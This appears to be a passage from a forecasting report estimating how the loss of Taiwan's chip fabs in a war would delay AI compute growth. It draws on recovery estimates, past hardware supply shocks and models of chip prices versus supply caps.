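In 2023, two people argued online about how much the loss of TSMC would matter. One had co-written a forecast that transformative AI was very unlikely by 2043, partly because an invasion of Taiwan could cut the supply of AI chips for many years. The other thought the forecast put too much weight on one company. Samsung had announced a 3 nm process before TSMC, though reportedly with poor yields, and the critic had the impression that Samsung was only about one generation behind and Intel about two. Nvidia had until recently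 also used Samsung to make some of its processors.

The forecaster agreed that transformative AI was feasible without TSMC but expected a delay of a few years, and listed what would have to happen first. Nvidia would bid for Samsung's capacity, and Samsung would work out which existing contracts it could get out of. Engineers at both companies would adapt Nvidia's designs to Samsung's manufacturing rules. Samsung would then make the masks (the plates that carry a chip's pattern), start production and fix the early yield problems. Finally, Samsung would need new fabs, because Apple and TSMC's other customers would want the same capacity.

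Most of the items on this list determine the waiting time, and the last determines how fast the gap closes. The critic's argument is mainly about the quality of Samsung's process. The earlier comparison of processes showed that being one generation behind reduces useful work on language models by a factor of about 1.3, which delays the main milestone by only about four months. So even if the critic is right about Samsung's technology, that is no reason to expect enough Samsung chips. *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports the forecaster's point about redesign. It says that one manufacturer's logic chips cannot directly replace another's in a shortage.

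The forecaster also described two situations in which Nvidia would struggle to get capacity. In 2023, Apple was making about $10 billion in profit a month and would probably have outbid Nvidia. By 2035, Nvidia might be so large that it already filled both TSMC's and Samsung's fabs, leaving it nowhere to move production. The present is between these two situations, because Nvidia has become far richer since 2023 and could probably outbid phone makers for Samsung's wafers, and much of Samsung's capacity still goes to other products. Packaging would limit how many of those wafers became working AI chips.

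The two came closer to agreeing. The critic accepted that a delay of a couple of years could push transformative AI past 2043 if it was otherwise likely to arrive shortly before then. The same list of steps also matters to someone who expects transformative AI in 2027 or 2028, because hardly any of the steps could be finished by then.

### From 20 months to 15 years

Published estimates of the recovery differ by a factor of nine. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites both extremes: 20 months for other firms to catch up with TSMC, and perhaps 15 years of world microprocessor production at early-2000s levels. It takes the 20-month figure from a report without giving the assumptions behind it. The figure is plausible for the technology gap, since it is a little less than the usual interval between process generations and the critic in the 2023 exchange placed Samsung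 about one generation behind. But it is too short for the recovery of the world's AI chip supply, because a new leading-edge fab alone takes more than twice as long.

The 15 years come from a 2022 newsletter essay about a hypothetical war or embargo that destroys Taiwan's chip industry. According to the essay, replacing the industry would cost trillions of dollars, and recovering the lost fabs, tools and engineering skill would take a very long time. The writer added in a later discussion that a war would also stop production at Samsung's and Intel's fabs in South Korea and the United States, because they need materials and parts from Taiwan that would take years to source elsewhere.

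Two studies from the same period give much shorter times. *Study Identifies Benefits and Vulnerabilities of Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Semiconductor Industry Association with Boston Consulting Group, 2021) estimates that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and cost $350 billion. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin et al., 2023), a RAND report, estimates that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to build and equip enough capacity to offset the loss. The report describes its assumptions about tools, permits and workers as optimistic.

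Access to Taiwan's engineers accounts for much of the difference. The association's director of technology policy, one of two specialists interviewed for the 2022 essay, thought that new fabs in the United States, Japan and South Korea would take at least a few years, in line with the association's study. But if the world also lost access to Taiwan's engineers, he expected it to be at least a decade behind, because nobody could guarantee that the new fabs would reach TSMC's yields. The other specialist thought that some experts would leave Taiwan and take their knowledge to fabs elsewhere, though only after a delay. Yadav and Reason consider a planned evacuation of key staff unlikely. It would depend on Taiwan holding out long enough and on somebody knowing which TSMC employees were irreplaceable.

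The estimates also differ in how much of the industry has to recover. The $350 billion covers Taiwan's foundries, while the essay's trillions are closer to the Semiconductor Industry Association's estimate of at least $1 trillion upfront to give every region its own complete supply chain. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome-inspired missile protection* gives an even longer time, at least 20 years for the United States to stop depending on chips from Taiwan and China. The world's supply of AI chips could recover long before then, so this figure is little help in projecting compute.

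The choice between the two extremes strongly affects a forecast. If the 20 months is treated as a wait before recovery begins after a 95% production loss, and the gap then halves every two years, the main milestone slips by about nine months. If production instead stayed at 5% of its old level for 15 years, the stock would grow from 100 units to only about 152, and the milestone would slip by more than ten years.

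Two to five years is a more reasonable range for AI chip production to regain its old level. The essay predates the Arizona fab's volume production, and AI companies need only the part of the chip industry that serves them to recover. Recovery in two years would require most of the engineers to be available somewhere. The US-Taiwan Business Council's *U.S., Taiwan, and Semiconductors* calls replacing Taiwan's chips nearly impossible, even over several years. That may well be true of all of Taiwan's chips, but AI chips take up only a small part of the world's advanced logic capacity.

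### The old trend or only the old growth rate

Both the three-year and the two-to-five-year estimates are for replacing the capacity Taiwan had when the studies were written. In the running example, baseline production grows eightfold in three years. If the world takes three years to restore what it lost, production will be back at its old level but still far below the trend. The published estimates can therefore be used to date the fourth column of the table, but not to determine whether the gap ever closes.

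Restored wafer capacity would produce more compute than it used to, because chip designs would have improved in the meantime. Suppose that production stops for three years and then resumes with the old number of wafers. If the compute from each wafer had improved by 49% a year, the recent growth rate of price-performance, compute production would restart at 3.3 times its old level, 59% below the baseline. If it then doubled every year, the main milestone would be delayed by 1.4 years, compared with 3.0 years if compute production restarted at its old level and about three months if it restarted on the baseline. The 49% is optimistic, since part of it came from better manufacturing processes, which a war might set back.

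To return fully to the old trend, chipmakers would have to rebuild Taiwan's fabs while also building everything they had planned for growth, using machines from the same toolmakers, which have little spare capacity. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, described chip production in May as a binding constraint on AI and expected it to limit the build-out for at least another year, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Unless toolmakers expand too, each machine that replaces a lost one leaves one fewer for adding capacity.

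AI could nevertheless return to its own trend while the chip industry as a whole stayed below its trend, by taking wafers, packaging and engineers from other products. High prices for AI chips would encourage this, but governments might not allow it. Martin and colleagues ran a crisis exercise with American officials and companies in which Taiwan resisted a Chinese quarantine and most of the supply of advanced chips disappeared. Participants from every group wanted the government to decide who got the remaining chips. Carmakers, hospitals and the armed forces would all have claims. If governments gave AI data centres low priority, their supply would recover later than total chip production.

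For the first several years, a return to the old growth rate from a lower level is therefore more plausible than a full catch-up. A full catch-up becomes more plausible later, once toolmakers have expanded and if AI can still take capacity from other uses. It is also more plausible if part of the Taiwanese industry survives, since repairs and returning staff would add to the new construction abroad.

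### What emergency spending could change

Money would probably help most with permits and construction. A government could waive reviews, pay for night and weekend work, and start preparing sites before settling the financing. If this cut the wait for new fabs from 4.5 years to three, the main milestone would slip by 1.1 years instead of 1.6 after a 95% loss with a two-year halving time. The delay to the nearer milestone would shrink more, from 3.4 years to 2.6. Three years after the shock, the stock would still be only 135 units, and the new fabs would supply most of the 65 still needed.

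Public money could also solve a problem that the forecaster in the 2023 exchange raised. Private investors may hesitate to build fabs during a war because a ceasefire could bring Taiwan's fabs back into production and make the new ones unprofitable. A government could remove this risk by promising to buy the new fabs' chips, but it would have to promise early because each month of hesitation postpones the new capacity by a month.

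Machines and skilled staff are harder to obtain quickly. Tom's Hardware puts the cost of a leading-edge fab at over $20 billion, of which the building accounts for only $4–6 billion, so a fab built faster would still have to wait for the equipment that makes up much of its cost. Toolmakers could send other fabs the machines they had been building for Taiwan, which would help for a year or so. After that, they would have to expand their own factories. Epoch AI acknowledges that its lead times leave out the limited supply of skilled staff. It also notes there is little evidence on how much time extra money can save.

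Large commitments already exist, but a war might undo some of them. Under a trade agreement signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government is to provide another $250 billion in credit, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. The total exceeds the 2021 study's $350 billion figure for replacing Taiwan's foundries, though it isn't all for fabs. Fabs that open before a war would reduce the initial loss. Any money still unspent when a war began would have to come from companies that had just lost most of their factories and from a government fighting an invasion, so a forecaster shouldn't count it as emergency spending.

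## What past hardware supply shocks looked like

Past recoveries in hardware industries can help a forecaster judge whether chip production would return to its old trend after the loss of Taiwan's fabs, or only to its old growth rate. Earthquakes, floods, an explosion and export bans have cut off supplies of chips or related hardware. To compare these cases with the paths described so far, the forecaster needs to work out from production figures which path each industry followed.

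### How to tell a level drop from a slowdown

On a logarithmic scale, production that grows at a constant rate follows a straight line. A level drop moves the line down without changing its slope, while a growth slowdown makes it flatter from the date of the shock. One equation can include both:

log(y) = a + b × t + c × DU + d × DT

Here y is production in year t, and a and b describe the line before the shock. DU and DT follow the notation in *Analysis of Price and Income Elasticities of Energy Demand in Ecuador* (2016). DU is 0 before the shock and 1 afterwards, so c measures the drop in level. DT is 0 before the shock and then counts the years since it, so d measures the change in growth. The table uses natural logarithms and gives the values for production in the running example, where b is 0.69.

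| Path of production | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| Full recovery after a short interruption | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting cut of 80% | −1.61 | 0 |
| Growth falls from 2 to 1.5 | 0 | −0.29 |
| 80% loss that halves every two years | −1.61 | about +0.55 for two years, then less |

Lost years have no separate row because, at constant growth, a shift of D years is the same as a level drop with c = −b × D.

The distinction between a drop in level and a change in slope comes from macroeconomics. In the 1980s many economists believed that national output had no fixed trend to return to, so every shock changed its path permanently. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that the standard tests would support this view even if output did return to a trend, as long as that trend had broken once. After allowing for a drop in level at the crash of 1929, he could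 reject the no-trend view for 11 of 14 long American series. In quarterly output after the Second World War, he found a change in slope at the oil shock of 1973. On his reading, only those two shocks had lasting effects.

Zivot and Andrews, in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, objected that Perron took the break dates as given. Someone who picks a date after looking at the data is more likely to find a break there. This is less of a problem for a fab loss, since news reports would give the date the fabs stopped. But chips take months to make and package, so deliveries would drop later.

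Curved trends cause more trouble. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) proves that when the true trend follows certain common curves, a test that assumes straight lines will almost certainly report a break in a long enough series, even if there was none. Europe 2031 projects that growth in AI compute will slow this decade even without a war. If it does, a forecaster who fitted a straight line to the years before an invasion would wrongly attribute that slowdown to the invasion.

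Production is a better series to test than the compute stock. After a lasting 80% cut in the running example, production drops at once and then doubles every year as before. The stock grows by a factor of only 1.2 in the first year, 1.33 in the second and 1.5 in the third, because new deliveries are small compared with the chips already installed. Someone who looked only at the stock for those three years would see a slowdown instead of a level drop.

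Even then, the test needs years of data from before and after the break. For most of the shocks below, the published figures cover only the weeks or quarters around the event. They can show how deep the loss was and when output regained its old level, but they can't rule out a small lasting drop.

### Earthquakes in Taiwan

The earthquake of 21 September 1999 hit the world's main cluster of foundries. Hsinchu's industrial park had 28 fabs, six of them TSMC's, according to Semiconductor Digest. TSMC (1999) reported that day that its buildings, water and power distribution had withstood the shaking, but the park had no normal electricity. TSMC had a quarter of its usual power on the third day and all of it on the fifth. Its wafer production was at 20% on the fifth day and 90% on the eighth. Its rival UMC recovered about as quickly, with 90% of its machines back in production within six days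 (*Return to Production for 90% of Fab Equipment*, 1999).

If TSMC made nothing for the first four days, it lost about six days of output in all, or 6–7% of a quarter's production, plus any wafers the earthquake ruined. In the running example, losing six days of production today would delay the nearer milestone by three days and the main milestone by less than five hours.

Later earthquakes did even less harm. After the April 2024 earthquake, TSMC restored up to 80% of its capacity within ten hours, according to PC Gamer's *Taiwanese chipmaking bounces back after last week's 7.4 magnitude earthquake*. Comparing this with 1999 somewhat overstates TSMC's improvement, because the 2024 earthquake struck the mountainous east of the island, away from most fabs. The memory maker Micron still had to scrap over 60% of the wafers in progress at one plant. Memory makers stopped quoting prices for a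 few days, but TrendForce estimated the loss at no more than about 1% of the quarter's output of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, according to I-Connect007's *DRAM Manufacturers Gradually Resume Production*. TrendForce expected the December 2025 earthquake to have a negligible effect because chipmakers could draw on inventory and spare capacity (*Dec. 27 Taiwan Quake*).

In all of these cases, production stopped for hours or days and then resumed on the baseline. The machines survived, and the engineers went back to work as soon as the power returned.

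### The 2011 floods and hard drives

The floods in Thailand did much more damage. At Western Digital's factory in Bang Pa-In, the water reached 1.8 metres and navy divers had to salvage the production tools, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Lessons of Thailand’s Flood*. Western Digital, then the world's largest maker of hard drives, resumed production after only 46 days. It lost its top position but later regained it. *Crisis management*, a case study based on interviews with Western Digital staff, attributes the recovery to the company's people and leadership, cash reserves, support from stakeholders and work to secure parts.

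After the 2011 floods in Thailand, world shipments of hard drives fell by 29% in the fourth quarter of that year, and the research firm IHS expected production to recover fully by the third quarter of 2012, according to CDRinfo's *Hard Disk Drive Prices Not Expected to Return to Pre-Flood Levels* (2012). Eddy (2012), in *HDD Market Recovering After Devastating Thai Floods*, gives the same figures. Supply Chain HQ (2012) applies the 29% only to drives made in Thailand, which would mean a smaller worldwide loss. It also reports that shipments then rose by 18%. If both percentages refer to world shipments, shipments were still about 16% below their pre-flood level after that rise.

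Prices took longer to recover than production. The average drive cost $51 before the flood and $66 in both the quarter it hit and the next, and IHS did not expect the old price to return until 2014. Retail prices did eventually return to their earlier level, as 3DTested's *HDDs Return to Pre-Flood Prices* reported. Because the price rose by almost as much as shipments fell, the industry's revenue dropped by only about 8%, so a forecaster who looked only at spending would have missed most of the fall in shipments.

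"Fully recovered" in these reports means that production was back at its level before the flood. For hard drives, a slow-growing product by 2011, that was close to the old trend. For AI chips it would not be. The running example makes the difference plain:

- Production falls 29% below the baseline in the first quarter, 16% in the second and 8% in the third, then returns to the baseline. The main milestone slips by about two days.
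- Production falls by the same percentages below its old level, regains that level after a year and then doubles annually. By then the baseline has doubled, so production is half of what it would have been, and the main milestone slips by almost a year.

Hard-drive makers never had to manage the first version, with rapid growth and repairs at the same time.

Annual hard drive shipments have since fallen well below their 2011 level, mostly because flash memory replaced hard drives in personal computers. A break test set at the date of the flood would probably show a large change in slope. The flood may have hastened the switch by raising hard drive prices, but flash was getting cheaper anyway, and the regression cannot separate the two effects. Forecasters would have the same problem after a war over Taiwan if something else, such as government limits on AI, changed at about the same time.

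### Price jumps with little or no lost output

On 4 July 1993 an explosion destroyed a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Explosion Destroys Tokyo Semiconductor-Material Factory* (1993), the plant made 11,000 tons a year of an epoxy resin for the plastic cases around chips, more than half of the world's supply, and the company had a one-month stockpile. The plant's share of this essential input was large enough to compare with Taiwan's share of AI chips.

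Memory prices rose within days. Tech Monitor reported increases of at least 30% on the spot market, where buyers without long-term contracts get their chips. Distributors were quoting $65 to $72 for a memory module that had cost $33 early in the previous week. The big computer makers had large inventories, so small firms that built a few dozen machines a day were the most exposed. In August, Tech Monitor wrote that most chip companies had one or two months of resin left, while Sumitomo had expected to be out of production for at least six months.

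On those figures, chipmakers should have run out in the autumn. By December the plant was running again and the industry's trade association said the shortage had been averted. The Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted* attributes the rise in memory prices to anticipation of a shortage. Memory prices therefore doubled without a large loss of chips.

Buyers reacted the same way to a fire at SK Hynix's memory plant in Wuxi, China, in September 2013. The plant made over 10% of the world's DRAM wafers, and spot prices rose by about 20% while nobody knew how long it would be closed, according to Evertiq (2013). Spot prices in the first weeks after a shock mostly reflect buyers' fears rather than the fall in production. A forecaster who used them to estimate the production cut in 1993 would have greatly overstated it.

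### The chip shortage of 2020–2023

The best-known chip shortage came mainly from shifts in demand during the pandemic and involved no comparable loss of fabs. Early in the pandemic, carmakers cancelled chip orders while people working at home bought more computers. By the time car sales recovered, foundries had promised the capacity to other customers. In early 2021, a winter storm shut several fabs in Texas and a fire damaged a Renesas plant in Japan. These closures worsened the shortage, but all of the fabs reopened within months.

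Worldwide shipments of silicon wafers grew by about 14% in 2021 and a little further in 2022, despite the chip shortage. Foundries raised their prices, and carmakers, who buy cheap chips made on old processes, had to close assembly lines. Shipments fell by about 14% in 2023, when the shortage was over and customers were using up the chips they had hoarded. In the regression, the shortage years would look like a boom and 2023 would look like a supply shock.

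The episode therefore provides almost no evidence about the loss of capacity. It does show that a shortage that barely shows up in total output can still stop production for a buyer with low priority at the fabs. It also suggests that the first years after a fab loss would be hard to interpret, since buyers who feared a shortage would order more chips than they needed and cut their orders later.

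### US export controls on China

The United States intended its export controls to cause a lasting loss of supply. In October 2022 it barred the sale to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, the leading AI chips at the time, and of many of the machines that make advanced chips. Nvidia then designed versions for China that exchanged data with each other more slowly. The United States restricted those too in October 2023, and it has changed the rules several times since.

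TSMC kept making the chips and other customers bought them, so a model of the world's compute needs no large adjustment. A model of China's compute needs both a level drop and a growth slowdown. The export controls on chips cause the level drop, because Chinese companies that have to buy weaker chips get less compute for their money. The controls on chipmaking machines cause the slowdown, because Chinese fabs that cannot buy the machines for the next process improve more slowly than their foreign rivals. The slowdown could matter more in the long run.

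Data to check this are scarce. Chinese companies stockpiled chips before the controls took effect, smuggled some afterwards and rented computing power abroad. The break also has no single date, because each change in the controls could have caused one. Total chip sales are too broad to help, because they can more than double while a country has trouble buying the few kinds of chip that matter most for AI. In September 2026, total sales were 124.9% higher than a year earlier in China and 191.7% higher in the Americas, according to 凤凰网's *刷新历史纪录！全球芯片Q3销售额破3.47万亿元* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures from the Semiconductor Industry Association. The controls could explain some of that difference, but so could the concentration of new data centres in the United States.

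### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped. On 2 March, drone strikes shut down Qatar's Ras Laffan gas complex. According to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*, this removed about 30% of the world's supply of helium, a by-product of natural gas that fabs use to cool wafers. South Korea had bought 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025. Hsiao (2026) found in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* that Taiwan was even more exposed, with nearly 88% of its rare gas imports coming from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier.

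In April, Epoch AI assessed which inputs to AI compute a long closure would threaten. It rated the risk to Asian fabs as low because chipmakers could pay almost any price for what they needed. The closure had cut off a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%. TSMC used about 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, but this cost roughly $3 billion, under 3% of its revenue. Epoch AI calculated that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the fabs. It was less sure about helium but expected chipmakers to outbid other users. It cites a figure of 24% for chipmakers' share of the world's helium use, so the two-thirds of supply that remained was almost three times what they needed.

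Epoch AI saw greater risks elsewhere. It considered the risk medium for data centres in Europe and Asia, higher for those in the Gulf, and highest for investment from the Gulf states, whose oil income pays for part of the AI build-out. It also warned that a dramatic escalation would change this assessment.

The disruption lasted a long time. A ceasefire agreement in June failed, and the United States resumed large-scale strikes on the night of 8 July, according to Soha's *Xuất khẩu LNG của Qatar đạt mức cao nhất* (2026), a Vietnamese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. Vestnik Kavkaza's *Hormuz LNG traffic hits highest in October since Iran war began* reported that Qatar exported 2.7 million tons of LNG in October, the most since the war began but less than half of February's 6.2 million. Qatar has said that Ras Laffan needs at least three years to return to full operation. The spot price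 of helium tripled, and American helium exports rose by 70%, according to VnExpress' *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn* (2026). By July, the big chipmaking economies of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were getting more helium from the United States than from any other country, according to customs data in Wang's *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (2026).

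Chip production still kept growing. World chip sales reached $517.7 billion in the third quarter, 24.1% more than in the second (Chen, 2026, *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter*). September sales were 146.8% higher than a year earlier (EconoTimes, 2026, *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%*). Dollar sales exaggerate the growth in production because memory was scarce and its price was rising. 凤凰网 cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that supply of the main kinds of memory would fall 4–5% short of demand in 2026, the widest gap since 2011.

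Wafer shipments are a better measure of quantity. SEMI (2026), the trade association for chip equipment and materials, reported that shipments of silicon wafers in the third quarter were 13.4% higher than a year earlier and 5.1% higher than in the second quarter. So revenue per square inch of silicon more than doubled in a year, because prices rose and chipmakers sold more valuable chips. Chipmakers also kept expanding. SEMI reported in December that they spent 45% more on equipment in that quarter than a year earlier.

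Epoch AI's judgement about fabs has therefore held up well, even though the crisis was longer than it looked in April. The figures rule out a level drop as large as forecasters expect from a Taiwan war, but not a small loss. Wafer shipments were partly recovering from a weak period, and if the helium shortage had reduced the industry's output by 2%, growth of 13.4% would have hidden it.

### What carries over to the loss of Taiwan's fabs

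Chipmakers could survive the helium shortage because they could outbid users who valued helium less. If Taiwan's packaging plants stopped, chipmakers would have almost nobody to outbid, since AI chips already use nearly all of that capacity. The Hormuz case is good evidence about a blockade of the Gulf and about the many materials of which AI chips use only a small share, but we can learn little from it about the loss of fabs and packaging plants.

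The earthquakes and the Thai floods are relevant to a conflict that leaves Taiwan's fabs standing. A blockade that cut off the fabs' power for a few weeks might end much as the 1999 earthquake did, with production near normal within days of the power's return. The floods show how plants recover from heavy damage, and they are the closest case to Taiwan in one respect, because they stopped the industry's largest producer, Western Digital. But Western Digital's rivals made equivalent drives, its engineers were safe, and it could clean and reuse many of its tools. An invasion could take away all three advantages. A forecaster who expects Taiwan's fabs to survive can assume a halt of weeks to a year. If the fabs are destroyed, construction times for new ones are better evidence than these recoveries.

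Export controls on China resemble a destroyed fab more closely in how long they last. They show how a country copes when it can't buy the best chips for years. But chipmakers elsewhere kept improving their chips, and China could still get some of them and learn from them. If TSMC's process were lost, there would be no better chips for anyone to buy, smuggle or copy.

For losses on the scale of a war, the longest record comes from national economies. Ben-David and Papell (1994), in *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, found that most of the countries they studied grew steadily for decades until GDP dropped suddenly and sharply. Most then grew at roughly twice their old rate for many decades and rose above their earlier path. In the regression, this would appear as a negative c followed by a positive d, as on a catch-up path, except that growth stayed high after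 the gap had closed.

This is the most encouraging precedent for a full recovery, but it took decades, and compute forecasts cover years. Many of those countries also rebuilt with techniques that the United States had kept developing throughout the wars. If TSMC's engineers and records were lost, the surviving chipmakers would have no such leader to copy, so the precedent best fits a war in which much of that knowledge reaches Samsung, Intel or TSMC's plants abroad.

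## A price spike or a cap on quantity

Chipmakers got through the helium shortage by outbidding other users. Modeling a fab loss as a rise in chip prices assumes that AI companies could do the same for chips, while modeling it as a cap assumes that for some time paying more can't increase the supply of chips and only affects who gets the existing ones.

In a price model, a buyer's new compute is its budget divided by the price:

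new compute = B / p

If the shock raises the price fivefold and the budget stays the same, the buyer gets 80% fewer new chips. If the budget also rises fivefold, the buyer loses nothing. Epoch AI's 2023 forecast works this way. Under a cap, a fixed total K goes to buyers in proportion to what they spend:

new compute = K × B / (everyone's spending)

If a developer that accounts for a fifth of all spending doubles its budget, its share rises from 20% to 33%, and the other buyers' combined share falls by the same amount. If every buyer doubles its budget, each gets the same quantity as before at twice the price.

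The price formula suits a buyer too small to move the market. In a forecast of the whole world's compute, it can count chips that were never made, because the formula leaves out the chips that other buyers lose when richer buyers outbid them in a shortage.

### One hundred wafers

The "someone else" could be a phone maker. Suppose the world makes 100 leading-edge wafers, AI uses 25 of them, and a shock cuts production to 20. If buyers share these in the old proportions, AI gets 5, an 80% loss. If AI outbids every other buyer, it gets all 20, a 20% loss. In the running example, a lasting production cut of 80% delays the main milestone by 2.3 years, and a lasting cut of 20% delays it by about four months.

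More generally, let a be AI's share of wafers before the shock, b its share afterwards, and s the fraction of all wafers that survive. AI then keeps this fraction of its old supply:

s × b / a

Since b can't exceed 1, outbidding can multiply AI's supply by at most 1/a. That is a factor of four in the example.

The 20% loss would also grow. AI buyers can take wafers from phones only once, and in the baseline they would have taken many of them anyway. Suppose AI would have used 50 of the 100 wafers a year later and all 100 the year after that. With only 20 wafers available, the loss rises from 20% to 60% and then to 80%, so outbidding other buyers has postponed most of the damage.

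### AI's share of leading-edge wafers

Published estimates of AI's share range from 12% to 86%, mainly because they cover different years and processes. The 12% is Epoch AI's figure, cited earlier, for the share of 3 nm to 5 nm wafers that the four largest AI chip designers used in 2025. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) covers only N3, TSMC's family of 3 nm processes, and puts AI's share of N3 output at just under 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Those figures include the processors and networking chips in AI servers as well as the AI chips themselves. N3 output used to go to phones and PCs, but the main families of AI chips are moving to N3 from older processes this year.

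TSMC's sales give a rough estimate of AI's share of all leading-edge output. In the third quarter of 2026, 2 nm chips brought in 8% of revenue, 3 nm chips 33% and 5 nm chips 28%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. If AI took 60% of the 3 nm output, none of the 2 nm, and between a third and two-thirds of the 5 nm, which includes Nvidia's Blackwell chips, its share by value would be 42% to 56%. The 5 nm assumption is a guess, but "about half" is a better starting estimate for a war that began today than 12% or 86%.

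The table shows the best case for AI, in which it wins every surviving wafer and production then grows at the old rate.

| AI's share before the shock | Loss if 20% of wafers survive | Delay to 3,200 units | Loss if 10% survive | Delay to 3,200 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | none | none | 17% | 3 months |
| 25% | 20% | 4 months | 60% | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 60% | 1.3 years | 80% | 2.3 years |
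| 86% | 77% | 2.1 years | 88% | 3.1 years |
| Old proportions, any share | 80% | 2.3 years | 90% | 3.3 years |

If AI's share is one half, outbidding all other buyers saves about a year. If the rest of the leading edge follows N3, outbidding them after a war in late 2027 could save only two or three months.

Outbidding other buyers would free up little packaging capacity, since AI chips already use nearly all of it. Chiam and colleagues think wafers have now replaced packaging as the main bottleneck, and they list alternatives to TSMC's own packaging plants. Amkor, an American company, has packaged chips for Nvidia, and Google and Amazon are starting to use Intel's EMIB packaging. These alternatives would matter a great deal if Taiwan's plants closed, but they add capacity rather than take it from other buyers.

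Wafer capacity redirected from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory yields only about a third as many bits. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would release ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of this year's demand for high-bandwidth memory. If the wafers used for that memory made high-bandwidth memory instead, they could meet only about a quarter of that demand.

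### Nvidia against Apple

In the 2023 exchange about losing TSMC, the forecaster thought Nvidia would probably not outbid Apple, which was earning about $10 billion a month. Apple still earns about that much, with net income of $30.7 billion for the quarter that ended in September 2026, according to Mynavi News' *Apple 7〜9月期は12％増収、iPhone・Macがけん引 年末商戦期の見通しは予想下回る* (2026). But Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the quarter to 25 October, or nearly $22 billion a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The same comparison of earnings now suggests that Nvidia would outbid Apple.

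Total profit is a poor test, though, because a company's highest bid for a wafer depends on what it would lose without that wafer. Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC* projects that TSMC will get about $33 billion from Nvidia in 2026 and $27 billion from Apple. If those payments are spread evenly over the year, Nvidia makes about $10 of gross profit for each dollar it pays TSMC, and Apple makes about $8. The gap may be narrower, because Nvidia has probably spent more than projected, or wider, because Apple's profit includes services that would continue for a while without new phones. Either way, Apple could bid several times today's price before it gave up its most profitable models.

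Nvidia could easily absorb such prices. Epoch AI estimates that logic chips make up only 13–14% of the component cost of an AI chip, while memory makes up most of it. Nvidia's costs are about a quarter of its revenue, so logic is roughly 3.5% of the selling price. If wafer prices rose to five times today's level, the cost of an AI chip would rise by about 14% of its current selling price.

TSMC's customers have already seen some of this competition. Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* reports that TSMC's chief executive told Apple in August 2025 to expect its largest price rise in years. Chiam and colleagues find that TSMC now gives AI customers clear priority over consumer electronics. But phone makers haven't lost out in absolute terms, since TSMC's smartphone revenue rose 10% in the third quarter even as smartphones' share of total revenue fell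 to 21%, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

So AI would probably win most of the surviving wafers at auction, but not all of them. If AI used half of all wafers before the loss and a fifth of wafers survived, it would lose 60% of its supply if it won every surviving wafer (b = 100%) and 68% if it won 80% of them.

### GATE's adjustment costs

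Between a price that anyone can pay and a cap that nobody can lift, there is a third option: let buyers have more compute sooner, at a steeply rising price. *GATE* does this with adjustment costs. Let x be the new compute bought in a year as a fraction of the installed stock. The average price, as a multiple of what a small buyer pays, is

[(1 + τx)^χ − 1] / (χτx)

The exponent χ sets how steeply costs rise, and Epoch AI's default is 4. The timescale τ is 2 years by default, so costs become significant once the stock grows faster than about 50% a year. Adding 10% to the stock costs 1.3 times the small buyer's price, adding 50% costs 3.75 times, and doubling the stock costs 10 times.

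These parameters are largely judgement. Epoch AI based the timescale on how long it took to build 635 fabs between 1990 and 2020. It set the exponent above the 2 it uses for ordinary capital because the chip supply chain is harder to expand. Across its exponent range of 3 to 5, the price of doubling the stock varies from 4 to 24 times the small buyer's price.

The defaults also look too steep for recent years. At the 2.6× growth in total capacity cited earlier, the formula gives an average price about 24 times that of a single H100. Buyers paid far less, so the shape of the curve is more useful than its level.

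This formula compares purchases with installed chips and has no term for fabs, so it handles sudden losses oddly. An attack that destroyed 80% of installed chips but no fabs would make 100 new units cost 37 times as much. The price wouldn't change if the attack instead destroyed 80% of the fabs but no data centres. To represent a fab loss, the modeller has to divide the timescale, τ, by the share of fab capacity that survives. If a fifth survives, τ rises from 2 years to 10.

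The next table applies this to the coming year of the running example, when the baseline adds 100 units to a stock of 100.

| AI budget for the year | New units if the price rises fivefold | New units with GATE's costs, τ = 10 | New units under a cap of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20 | 35 | 20 |
| Doubled | 40 | 43 | 20 |
| Five times as large | 100 | 57 | 20 |
| Ten times as large | 200 | 70 | 20 |

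With an unchanged budget, buyers get more under GATE's costs than under the cap. This is because most of their old spending was a premium for growing fast, and buying less avoids the steepest part of that premium. If they increase their budget, each extra dollar buys less than the one before, and they would have to spend 37 times as much to get all 100 units.

GATE's planner, which chooses investment to maximise the long-run value of consumption, would therefore tend to delay some purchases until the stock had grown. But even the corrected formula assumes that buyers receive everything they pay for within the same year. This makes the first year after a fab loss look better than it would be, because higher bids can't produce chips from fabs that haven't been built.

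### Outbidding first, new capacity later

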